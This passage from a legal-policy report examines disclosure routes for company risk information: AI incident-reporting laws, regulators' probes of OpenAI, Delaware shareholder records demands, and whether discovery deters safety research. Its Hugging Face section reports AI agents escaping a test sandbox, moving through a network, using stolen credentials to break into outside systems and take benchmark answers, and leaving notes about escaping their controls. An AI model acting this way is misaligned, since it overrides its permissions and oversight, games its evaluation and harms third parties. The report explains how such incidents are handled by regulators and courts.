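Another gap is in the reporting of incidents that nearly caused a disaster. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also trigger a report, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack on Hugging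 Face shows that better rules on sharing information are needed.

### British Columbia's order to OpenAI

After the press linked ChatGPT to the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices and its products' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to hand over the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner announced the challenge in the OIPC's online *Newsroom* on October 27, more than eight months after the shooting.

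A month before that announcement, OpenAI argued that the victims' lawsuits belonged in British Columbia instead of California. According to Weichel, one reason it gave was that many witnesses and records were in the province, where a court could more easily compel them. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI probably meant evidence from people such as police officers and doctors. But a plaintiff who had to sue in British Columbia would still need OpenAI's internal records, most of which are presumably in California.

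The commissioner's legal role also limits the investigation. A privacy regulator can ask how ChatGPT used personal information, and this one is asking whether that use was appropriate given that the chatbot's replies might influence behavior. That question covers much of what was said in the conversations, but less of why OpenAI's staff did not call the police, which is what the victims' families most want to know.

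The American lawsuits may make the conversations public first. A California judge has ordered their release with some redactions, The Canadian Press reports. British Columbia's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that it will examine the role of AI and can go ahead alongside the police investigation. Inquests hear witnesses in public, but the coroner would probably have trouble forcing OpenAI employees in California to testify.

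Even an investigation that reaches a result can take years. The commissioner and three other Canadian privacy regulators began investigating ChatGPT in 2023 and released their findings on May 6, 2026, according to MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. They studied only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, according to the report published by OIPC. But they took into account changes OpenAI made after seeing their preliminary findings, so the investigation had some effect before the findings were public.

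Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, fought these regulators in court before OpenAI did. Scassa notes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that Clearview has brought several such challenges.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) says the test machines had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an internal server. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, they broke into its systems and took the solutions from its main database.

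Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face then published a long technical report, and OpenAI added a seven-point update, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed in the update that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services during the attack, and into a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings.

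All of this came out in less than two weeks, without a regulator or plaintiff forcing disclosure. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was studying the traces it had left, so OpenAI may have had little choice. The episode is weak evidence of what a developer would disclose about an escape that no outsider had noticed.

OpenAI's first account also left unclear how the company learned of the activity. It wrote in July that its own security team had discovered it, but has since said that it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face contacted it. Both statements could be partly true if OpenAI's staff had noticed something odd without understanding it.

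OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it did, but warn that the rule may not cover future incidents.

The dispute is partly about an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing. OpenAI could say that it was running an internal test and never meant to touch another company's systems. Its position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had apparently already released, than for the unreleased model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would have depended much more on whether an accidental attack on a live website counts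 as real-world testing.

The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Even without a report, the AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

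OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the investigation, which also covers Anthropic because one of its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the requests cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of, how outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor their use.

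*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on November 16 the office briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work. The office must protect the companies' confidential information, so the public may never read the answers themselves.

The 15 American state attorneys general began by telling OpenAI, in their August 3 letter, to preserve its records of the attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). These included notes the agent had left for itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

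A letter of this kind mainly makes any later deletion of logs much harder to excuse; it does not entitle the states to see anything. The unreleased model may also have survived. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it, so an expert might one day be able to test the version that carried out the attack.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had joined the letter (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). Later in August, his office subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala (*OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

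In its July update, OpenAI mentioned only "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials. The public had no total for losses of control until California investigated and reported more than 80 in its complaint. The two counts may cover different things, since an agent can escape its limits without using anyone's credentials.

### How one route leads to another

An attorney general often investigates first and sues later, as California did with OpenAI. The investigation tells the state whether it has a case and lets it write a more detailed complaint than a private plaintiff could. If a company answers a subpoena poorly, as California says OpenAI did, a judge can enforce it. A lawsuit also lets the state seek penalties and depose employees under a judge's supervision. However, California's suit also allows OpenAI to demand discovery from the state.

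According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the preservation letter suggests that states may look for violations of consumer protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Investigators would seek different records for each. A consumer protection case would start with what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, while a computer-crime case would depend more on what the agents did and what the staff running them intended.

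Private plaintiffs can benefit from an investigation by asking for copies of whatever the company gave the government, which lawyers call cloned discovery. This takes the company little work because it has already collected the documents, but some judges require the plaintiff to show how each category is relevant to the private claim. If the FTC had questioned Tarn about both medical advice and toxins, the Oakland man could probably get the answers about medical advice but not the ones about toxins.

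Governments also get information from private lawsuits. The consumer product agency, for example, obtained everything Yamaha had handed over in years of private suits. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several cases against AI developers, told Axios that with Washington in "complete political gridlock", firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". Clarkson has a business interest in this view, but Florida's complaint against OpenAI did borrow from private suits.

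An American plaintiff would have little chance of getting the EU's AI Office's file on OpenAI, but could ask the company for its own copies of what it sent to the office. OpenAI could object that companies will be less candid with European officials if American lawyers can read their answers. American judges have sometimes accepted that argument in antitrust cases.

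## Can shareholders obtain a company's internal risk documents?

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can obtain some internal risk documents, but since 2025 they have mostly been limited to those showing what the board of directors saw and discussed. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder ask to inspect a company's internal documents, which is called a books-and-records demand. Unlike ordinary discovery, it doesn't require an injury or a complaint that has survived a motion to dismiss. Shareholders can then use the documents to support an oversight claim, which alleges that directors ignored serious risks.

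### Making the demand

A shareholder needs only one share to request internal documents from a Delaware corporation. Suppose a retired teacher owns a share of Tarn, one such corporation, and reads in a newspaper that its chatbot has told people to stop taking prescribed drugs. She writes to Tarn under oath, describing the documents she wants and why. Her purpose has to relate to her interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible mismanagement qualifies, but general curiosity about AI safety doesn't.

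A shareholder also needs a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which Delaware judges call the lowest burden of proof in the state's law. She doesn't have to show that wrongdoing is likely, or that it would support a winning lawsuit. Shareholders of the opioid distributor AmerisourceBergen met this test, and a judge ordered the company to hand over board-level documents about opioid investigations, according to Fox Rothschild. News reports can also help a shareholder meet the test. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) describes a divided ruling in March that accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay" in support of a demand made to Paramount after press reports about the company's sale. The ruling could matter to shareholders of AI developers, who also have to rely heavily on press reports.

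If Tarn refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the teacher can sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury. Lawyers often ask for a trial within 60 to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *A Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands*, but it can take longer. Shareholders of the software company Dayforce sent their first demand in September 2025, and by Christmas the company had given them 54 documents without a court order. They sued in January 2026, had a half-day trial in June and got a ruling in August.

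The teacher may not be free to publish what she receives. As Duane Morris explains, Delaware law doesn't presume that inspected records are confidential, but judges can impose reasonable restrictions. The 2025 amendments also let the company set such restrictions and redact passages unrelated to her purpose. Tarn can require her to agree that everything it hands over counts as part of any complaint she later files on the subject. The judge can then read the documents she chose not to quote, which makes it harder for her to build a case on a few alarming sentences.

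### Why oversight claims usually fail

In an oversight claim, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. These suits are also called Caremark claims, after a 1996 Delaware case. Shareholders can argue that the directors never set up a system to learn about a central danger, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, not just with poor judgment. The shareholders must also normally ask the board to bring the suit itself, unless they can show that too many directors couldn't consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable. Before discovery begins, the shareholders need specific facts about what the directors knew. Courts have called this an "extremely high burden" for anyone relying on public information, according to *Corporate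 Law, Retooled*, an article written before the 2025 amendments. From the mid-1990s, judges told shareholders to use section 220 first. The article reports thirteen times as many section 220 suits in 2004–2018 as in 1981–1994.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder used board minutes to support a suit against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety, and the board had no committee responsible for it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. At that stage, it was enough that the board had no system for keeping directors informed about food safety, even without a memo proving that they knew about the listeria.

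### Boeing before and after the settlement

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software relying on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders used section 220 to obtain more than 630,000 pages of Boeing's records, including minutes and emails.

These documents showed that no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, and that the board didn't regularly discuss it. The directors' first call about the Indonesian crash was more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to put off their own investigation while regulators carried out theirs. The second plane crashed the next month. Within days, a director proposed by email that the board devote most of a meeting to quality, but worried that this might imply the directors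 had lost confidence in management.

In September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let most of the case against the directors continue. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021), the shareholders had made both kinds of oversight claim, arguing that the board had no adequate system for reporting on safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

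The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, called it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in Delaware's court. It was about 1 percent of what the crashes cost Boeing, which *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) puts at $22.5 billion. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant experience, and separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

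In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders demanded records and sued again, and this time they lost. Zurn (2026) found in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the board had discussed safety at every meeting and that its new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Executives had told the directors about defective parts, debris left in planes and a loss of experienced workers, and how they planned to deal with these problems. Zurn concluded that none of this was a warning of continuing legal violations or imminent disaster that the directors had ignored in bad faith.

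The first settlement had produced many of the records that defeated the second suit. *Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance* (Gorga and Halberstam, 2014) argues, as Zambrano does, that the threat of discovery improves companies' conduct, including their monitoring and record-keeping. Boeing's reforms fit that argument, but they didn't prevent another serious failure. Directors who receive many reports are also harder to sue, whether or not the reports make planes safer.

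The public still learned something from the failed suit, because Zurn's opinion quotes a June 2023 presentation to the safety committee. The presentation reported that repairs of earlier defects had risen by 2.4 percent since 2022.

### Meta's privacy case

Meta's shareholders had a different advantage, a federal order on protecting users' privacy that the company, then called Facebook, had agreed to in 2012. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of as many as 87 million users. Shareholders demanded records, and in 2019 a Delaware judge ordered the company to produce some of them, including certain emails. Shareholders later sued directors and executives, accusing them of letting the company break the 2012 order.

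A warning is easier to identify when the company already has a specific legal duty. In 2023 a judge refused to dismiss the main claims in a shareholder suit involving Meta. The case went to trial in July 2025, about seven years after the shareholders' first demands, and settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. The defendants' side later agreed to pay Meta $190 million. This case was separate from the suits over teenagers' use of Instagram.

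### What changed in 2025

Delaware narrowed section 220 in March 2025, when some companies had left the state and others were considering leaving. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) lists nine kinds of document that a shareholder can normally inspect. The ones useful for a safety investigation are the minutes of board and committee meetings, and material given to directors "in connection with actions taken". The others include bylaws, annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence.

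The phrase about actions could limit what the teacher can see. If Tarn's directors received the report on the 60 toxin attempts before voting to release the chatbot, the teacher should be able to see it. If they only heard a briefing and made no decision, Tarn could argue that the slides aren't covered, though the minutes would be.

Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) point out that the standard list does not include emails or text messages. Zeberkiewicz helped draft the amendments. To get an email, a shareholder must now show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might include emails.

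Emails were not always easy to get before the amendments, so the amendments changed less than they otherwise would have. Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) describes a December 2025 decision under the old law, where informal documents were still the exception. But the old law gave judges more freedom to order companies to produce them when the minutes contained little information.

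Early rulings suggest that the new test is difficult to meet when a company contests it:

- In December 2025 Wright (2025), in *Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, granted a former chief executive nearly everything he wanted, including extra records. But the company had failed to defend itself, so the court accepted his factual claims as true.
- In February 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026) refused a shareholder's request for bank statements, invoices and other records beyond the standard list.
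- In August 2026 Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, ordered the company to hand over financial forecasts that the board had reviewed, but not informal messages about the chief executive's future job.

The Dayforce shareholders pointed out that some private board sessions had no separate minutes. Mitchell replied that missing minutes don't prove that useful emails exist. Shareholders are therefore in much the same position as a plaintiff who must explain what source code will show before seeing it. One contested case went somewhat better for the shareholder. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that a magistrate specified additional documents for the company to provide, but the shareholder wanted them to value shares, not to investigate a danger.

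The amendments probably hinder a case like *Marchand* less than one about ignored warnings. Minutes can show that a board never discussed safety, but proving that directors understood a warning and deliberately did nothing may require the emails in which they reacted to it.

### Which AI developers the law covers

| Developer | Where it is incorporated | Who holds shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Delaware | Public investors, with the founders controlling most votes |
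| Meta | Delaware | Public investors, with Zuckerberg controlling most votes |
| OpenAI | Delaware, as a public-benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and employees |
| Anthropic | Delaware, as a public-benefit corporation | Founders, employees and investors, including Amazon and Google |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Texas, since 2024 | Elon Musk, other investors and employees |

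Anyone who buys a share of Alphabet or Meta can demand to inspect the company's records. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money from private investors, who may have accepted limits on their inspection rights. Start-ups often ask employees to waive these rights in exchange for stock options. When the e-cigarette maker Juul relied on such a waiver, the Delaware court left open whether it was valid, according to the law firm Duane Morris. People who invest through a separate fund that buys an AI developer's shares own part of the fund, so they may have no right to inspect the developer's records.

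Texas has stricter rules. To inspect records, a shareholder must generally have owned shares for six months or hold at least 5 percent of the company's shares. A 2025 law excludes most emails and texts from inspection. It also lets many companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf if they own less than 3 percent, which would be a $30 billion stake at a company worth $1 trillion.

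Shareholders of a public-benefit corporation have no broader right to inspect documents than other shareholders, but at least every two years directors must give them a statement on how they have promoted the company's stated public benefit. Directors must also balance profit against that benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Members of the public can't enforce this balancing duty. Shareholders can, but they generally need 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. An ordinary oversight claim has no such minimum in Delaware.

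OpenAI's structure creates another obstacle. Its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release, is part of the board of the company's parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Section 220 covers some records of a company's subsidiaries but doesn't mention those of its parent. A shareholder could request any documents the committee gave the company's board, but might have no right to the committee's own minutes.

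### What the Tarn shareholder could learn

The teacher probably couldn't get the researcher's memo about prescription drugs unless somebody had given it to the board. She could still find out whether the directors had received any safety test results before they approved the release. If several years of minutes never mentioned safety, she would have the start of a claim like the one against Blue Bell. If the minutes recorded regular briefings, she would probably lose, as Boeing's shareholders did in 2026, even if the briefings left out the worst results.

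New safety laws could help her, because Delaware judges are more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal violations than for accepting a business risk that turned out badly. Minutes showing that Tarn's directors knew the company was breaking the reporting rules in California's SB 53 would be much stronger evidence than minutes showing they knew its chatbot sometimes made mistakes.

A shareholder's demand for documents would be a private letter, so outsiders might hear of it only if she sued. The company can also settle the demand by giving her a few dozen documents under a confidentiality agreement, if they satisfy her.

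A Tarn director has much broader access. Section 220 lets directors inspect corporate records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and to refuse, the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A director who had heard about the toxin report could ask for the prompts, the scores and the manager's messages without meeting the compelling-need test. The director would normally have to keep them confidential but could use them to argue against releasing the chatbot.

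## Does the threat of discovery discourage companies from studying risks?

The threat of discovery has discouraged some companies from studying risks, but it can also push a company to fix a hazard before anyone sues. Nobody knows which effect is stronger overall. Most of the evidence comes from companies whose files were disclosed in lawsuits, and a company that quietly fixed its product is less likely to be among them.

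Suppose Tarn suspects that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and expects to pay $10 million in damages if it does nothing. A $1 million test and a $3 million repair would cut the damages to $2 million, for a total of $6 million, so testing would save money. But if the only repair is a delay that costs $12 million, the total rises to $15 million. Testing the chatbot and releasing it anyway could cost even more, because a jury that saw the results might award $20 million. Tarn's cheapest choice is then not to test. Fear of discovery should therefore encourage research into problems that are cheap to fix and discourage research into expensive ones.

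There is some evidence that lawsuits lead companies to fix hazards. Boeing created a safety committee after its shareholders sued. Within days of the March 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that companies were turning their attention to children's safety, especially age checks. Because it came out so soon, that report is closer to a forecast than a finding.

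### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct why the company kept releasing C8. By the early 1980s DuPont knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down, and built up in human blood. After a supplier's study found defects in rat fetuses, the company monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbors.

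In 1984 DuPont found C8 in local tap water, and its executives met that May to consider three options. The table gives the value of each option in 1984 dollars.

| Option | Cost to DuPont |
|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | About $1.1 billion in lost profits |
| Keep using it, but burn the waste in an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Keep using it and releasing it | Nothing at first, but about $100 million in penalties if caught |

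DuPont chose the third option and more than doubled production. It eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and related costs, mostly under deals it made in 2004–05 and 2017. But these payments were so far off that their present value in 1984 was small. At the 9.8 percent interest rate of the time, $31 million invested in 1984 would have grown enough to pay the $670 million settlement of 2017.

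An executive who cared only about profit would have built the incinerator if its cost was less than the expected penalty. The break-even point is:

chance of detection × $100 million = $18.8 million

Polluting paid if the chance of detection was below about 19 percent. If the executives thought it was 10 percent, the expected penalty was $10 million, and polluting saved almost $9 million on balance. The harm to the health of 70,000 people living nearby was at least $369 million, about 20 times the cost of the incinerator. If the penalties had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have paid only if the chance of detection was below 7.4 percent.

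Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's executives put the chance of being held to account as high as 19 percent, because it took several unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the first case through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realizing that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a huge health study. If four independent events each have a 50 percent chance, the chance that all four happen is only about 6 percent.

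This is the weakest part of the argument, because DuPont could have been caught in other ways. For example, an employee of 3M, which supplied the C8, had reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator. The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later penalty, although DuPont had been releasing C8 since 1951. If the incinerator had prevented only 60 percent of those penalties, polluting would have paid at any chance of detection below 31 percent. The executives also may not have been making this calculation. The memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out key facts.

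The evidence that DuPont avoided research is more direct. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure to C8, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about the chemical.

One possible response is to narrow discovery so that companies have less to fear from their own research. Sergio Campos, who reviewed an early version of the DuPont study for Jotwell, argues that this could backfire, because companies have more reason to break the law and hide the evidence if plaintiffs are less likely to find it. In the Tarn example, narrower discovery would make it safer to run the test but also to ignore the result.

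### Research at Meta after the leak

On September 15, 2021, a day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Instagram research that Haugen had leaked, Mark Zuckerberg emailed Meta's top executives. He was considering "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such things and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email in discovery, although its subject line included the words "privileged and confidential".

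According to Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a story from The Verge, executives then considered options ranging from centralizing the teams that studied sensitive subjects to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. They chose to centralize, which would give the company more control over who saw the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called continuing the research "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to problems with a clear link to Meta's products.

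9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* overstates Zuckerberg's email, in which he also said that Meta deserved praise for studying these problems. He was reacting to a leak and bad press, not to discovery. Meta ended Project Mercury before both the leak and the families' lawsuits.

By late 2022, lawsuits were an explicit reason to limit research at Meta. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, an October 2025 ruling, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia describes four internal documents in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. The lawyers wanted to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. They also tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in court.

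Williams held that the advice lost its privilege because there was probable cause to think it furthered a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She did not decide whether Meta had followed the advice. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. An appeals court found no clear and indisputable error and left her ruling in place in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's challenge.

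Federal judges have been more protective of Meta's lawyers. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a judge in California refused to lift privilege from certain documents about research on young users. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ruled that messages in which lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, but he ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). This compromise is useful because the states can compare the original deck with the final version and see what changed without reading the legal advice.

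Meta continued to study teenagers while it was being sued, running large Instagram surveys in 2023 when hundreds of families already had cases against it. The lawsuits seem to have affected what its researchers could ask and write down more than whether they did research. Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research* summarizes more serious allegations about the company's virtual-reality products. Critics claim that Meta told researchers to delete evidence of children being sexually propositioned, and that it stopped collecting data that showed users under ten.

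Testimony in 2026 was mostly about whether to publish research and how far to trust it. A senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should keep user research internal because outsiders would misrepresent it, as he thought they had after the leak (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). In the same trial, a former safety executive said Meta's definition of "problematic use" was weakened by a lack of data (Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*). In New Mexico, jurors watched Zuckerberg dispute a company researcher's statement that Facebook's average effect on well-being was slightly negative (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*).

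### Google's deleted chats

Google's antitrust cases involved limits on its records rather than on its research. For years, its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had wrongly left this choice to employees after it had a duty to preserve evidence for a suit by Epic Games and others. He later told the jury it could assume the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google, and the jury found against the company.

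In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta criticized Google for training employees to avoid creating evidence, but he imposed no penalty because he had already found that the company held an illegal monopoly in search. Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in a 2025 ruling on advertising technology. Google therefore faced a penalty for the deletions in one of the three cases. None of the cases concerned product safety, but an AI developer could use the same deletion settings for its engineers' chats about a dangerous test result.

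### An attempt at measurement

No study seems to have measured how much safety research companies abandon because they fear discovery. The closest evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late for reduced penalties. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

Fear of penalties apparently kept companies from giving the regulator a great deal of information. But they already had that information, so this doesn't show whether fear also kept them from running studies. Some companies may also have reported trivial risks just to be safe. A better study would compare how much testing similar companies did before and after a change in discovery rules.

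### System cards and the AI developers

AI developers publicly report many faults in their own products. A system card, the report that usually accompanies a new model, may describe how often the model deceived its testers or helped with a dangerous request. If Tarn's system card had reported the 38 dangerous answers from its researcher's test, the Oakland man's lawyer could have quoted it in the complaint, long before discovery.

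A candid card is evidence that Tarn knew of the danger, but it doesn't create liability by itself. It helps the plaintiff if Tarn then released the chatbot unchanged. If Tarn had first added a filter that cut the failures from 38 to one, the card would help show that Tarn had taken reasonable care. Publishing the result also makes it harder to accuse Tarn of concealment, and concealment can lead a jury to award punitive damages.

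*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. It relies partly on research in the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good risk-management records could help a company. The argument is reasonable but applies best to companies that act on what they find.

No leading developer seems to have said publicly that lawsuits make it test or publish less. A developer's lawyers would advise against saying so, because plaintiffs would quote the statement. Vanian's *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (2026) raises the concern that researchers' work can become a liability. Eberly's summary of that report in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* notes that much less is public about how AI products affect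 people, especially children, than about how the models behave.

This is what we would expect if developers feared discovery, because tests of whether a model can help build a weapon seldom matter in an injury suit, while a study of suicidal users could matter in dozens of them. But it could also have other causes. California and the EU require developers of the largest models to assess catastrophic risks, and following users for months is slower than testing a model.

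### What each remedy gives up

Lawmakers can require the test so that Tarn can't choose to stay ignorant, but companies may comply only on paper. The 1976 federal law on toxic chemicals required companies to report substantial risks. DuPont reported C8 under several names, which made the results hard to connect. When exposure exceeded the company's own safety limit of 1 part per billion, it raised the limit to 150. SB 53 leaves a similar opening by letting each AI developer write its own safety framework. If an agency chose the tests instead, developers would have less room to evade them, but the list would soon be out of date.

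A settlement can also pay for the research. DuPont's 2004 settlement set up an independent panel of scientists, and the plaintiffs' lawyers offered each resident $400 to take a blood test and answer questions. About 65,000 people took part. The panel did excellent research and had linked C8 to six diseases by 2012, but that was 28 years after the executives' meeting.

Tougher penalties for destroying records would make deletion riskier. In the DuPont litigation, the company's leading C8 toxicologist destroyed his evidence, and the judge ruled that the jury would be told to assume it was unfavorable. The judge also ordered a search of another scientist's computer. The recovered files showed the public that she had originally favored the limit of 1 part per billion, which an assumption could not have revealed. But these penalties apply only once a company has a duty to preserve its records.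 They do nothing about studies that were never run, and they may lead employees to write less.

Aviation offers limited protection for people who report problems. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't impose a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines run similar programs, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain those reports.

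A similar system for AI could bring regulators reports of near misses that would never lead to a lawsuit. But it would hurt injured people if the protection kept evidence from them. Tarn, for example, could send every damaging result through the protected channel and then refuse to produce it in discovery. A narrower rule would protect the report to the agency but not the original test results. The Oakland man could then still get his evidence, but Tarn would keep much of its original reason not to test.

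The last remedy is to make ignorance a weaker defense. American courts already expect manufacturers to test their products in proportion to the danger, and a federal appeals court applied that rule to asbestos makers in 1973. Following common practice is not enough either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, though most tugs didn't have one.

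Oversight claims like the one against Blue Bell's directors put similar pressure on boards. Shapira and Zingales report that law firms responded to such rulings by telling boards to document their safety discussions carefully. Companies may therefore write more about safety when a lack of records can be used against them.

The drawback is that juries would judge missing tests in hindsight, when the danger is obvious, and a developer can't test for everything. The Oakland man would still have to show that a careful developer would have run a particular test and that it would probably have revealed the problem. His best evidence might be a system card showing that one of Tarn's competitors had run the test and found the same fault.

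## Did disclosed documents lead to regulation, and how quickly?

Binding rules have come anywhere from a few months to 23 years after damaging company documents were disclosed, and the documents were usually only one of several causes. Visible deaths, an agency that already has the power to act, and weak opposition seem to matter more than the documents, though they had a clearer effect on what some of the rules require.

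| Hazard | Key documents public | How they came out | First major binding rule | Years between | Did officials cite the documents? |
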